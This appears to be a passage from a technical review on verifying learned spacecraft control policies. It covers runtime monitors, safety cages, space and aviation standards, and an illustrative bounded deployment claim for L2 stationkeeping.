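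The small satellite in the Aerospace Corporation's study had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues tested a monitor called BetterNet, which predicts performance from the network's internal activations. They fitted it to simulated flights, then applied it to the flight data. BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

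Almost six minutes of warning is encouraging, but the policy had not malfunctioned. It turned away from the target because the Sun was approaching, as its designers intended, and someone who knew the Sun's path could also have predicted the turn. A single event is also not enough to establish how often the monitor would raise false alarms or miss failures. The paper leaves evaluation of its safety filter's performance to later work.

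Operators can rely less on the policy if they can check its output before use. NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, which launched in September 2025 to an orbit around L1, has used reinforcement learning from the start of its mission. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*, by Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, describes a network that builds observation schedules from blocks of images but does not control the spacecraft's motion. The software prevents choices that would break power or temperature limits, and the team can check the finished schedule against the mission's constraints.

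Stationkeeping near L2 could use a similar check. Three numbers specify a burn, and burns are about three weeks apart, so ground operators have time to simulate each proposed burn before approving it. A planetary landing policy could not be checked this way. The AI4GNC Consortium adds that a lander must work on its first flight, with no chance to build up evidence in stages.

### Standards and guidance

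The Safety Cage on InnoCube is a set of rules that intervene before the system reaches a dangerous state. It follows a proposal in the *Machine Learning Handbook* of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which develops standards for European space projects. The handbook also proposes analyzing how each part could fail and how serious the effects would be, and the InnoCube team did this before choosing the rules. This approach is useful for known hazards. For a halo orbit, the analysis should also include failures that break no safety limit, such as slowly wasting propellant.

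Aviation has a standard, ASTM F3269, for architectures in which a monitor can switch from a complex controller to a fallback. He et al. (2022) based their design on it. The learned component is harder to certify. In 2022, He et al. described standards for it as still under development and cited a 2021 text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

ESA's position in May 2026 was still cautious. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, recommends combining machine learning with existing control methods and using it only where it adds something. He calls verification a hard problem, expects the breakthroughs to come from the car industry and civil aviation, and says nobody has yet shown that proposed methods work for larger systems. He recommends experiments in orbit more strongly for machine learning than for other technologies.

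The L2 stationkeeping policy does not clearly add anything. In the comparison from random starts, the constrained optimiser used less propellant and, unlike the policy, always ended its arcs within 100 km. A faster onboard calculation has limited value when the next burn is three weeks away. The case for a learned policy would be stronger on missions with frequent manoeuvres or long communication gaps.

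### A bounded deployment claim

A bounded claim states where the evidence applies and what could make it invalid. The values below are invented, but they follow from the calculations for the running case.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Policy 3.1, monitor 2.0 with fixed alarm limits, and a conventional optimiser on the ground as fallback |
| Conditions | The Sun-Earth L2 reference orbit, starting errors up to 150 km, sensor noise of 5 km, three momentum unloads per cycle |
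| Requirement | Within 100 km at the end of each cycle and never outside at two checks in a row, after half a year to settle; under 5 m/s of propellant use in any year |
| Performance | No failures in 3,000 simulated ten-year flights, so a failure probability below 0.1% in this simulator, with 95% confidence |
| Faults covered | Missed burns, thrust at least 20% too low, corrupted network weights |
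| Detection | All of 300 simulated failures detected for each kind of fault, so a miss rate below 1% for each, with 95% confidence |
| Detection delay | In all these tests, an alarm within one 21.67-day cycle and before the error reached 150 km, which leaves 30 days if the fallback can recover from 500 km |
| False alarms | At most a 5% chance of any in ten years, according to simulation |
| Faults not covered | Errors in a sensor that the policy and monitor share, and two faults at once |
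| Remaining assumptions | No missing force moves the spacecraft more than 2 km per cycle; real faults resemble the injected ones; ground tracking is independent of the onboard sensor |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A software change, an input outside the tested range, or flight data that contradict an assumption |

The overall probability of an undetected failure cannot be calculated in this example without fault rates for the hardware. Suppose the covered faults have a combined 5% chance of occurring in ten years, based on records. Even if every one would make the flight fail, a miss rate of 1% adds 0.05%. A healthy spacecraft has a 0.1% chance of failure, and counting all of those failures as undetected brings the total to 0.15%. A 1% chance that an assumption is wrong in a way that matters would raise it to 1.15%.

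Flight data can test some of the assumptions. If ground tracking shows a steady, unexplained drift of 6 km per cycle, the assumed limit of 2 km is wrong, even if the spacecraft is still well inside its 100 km band. Engineers would then have to add the missing force to the simulator and repeat the tests before renewing the claim.
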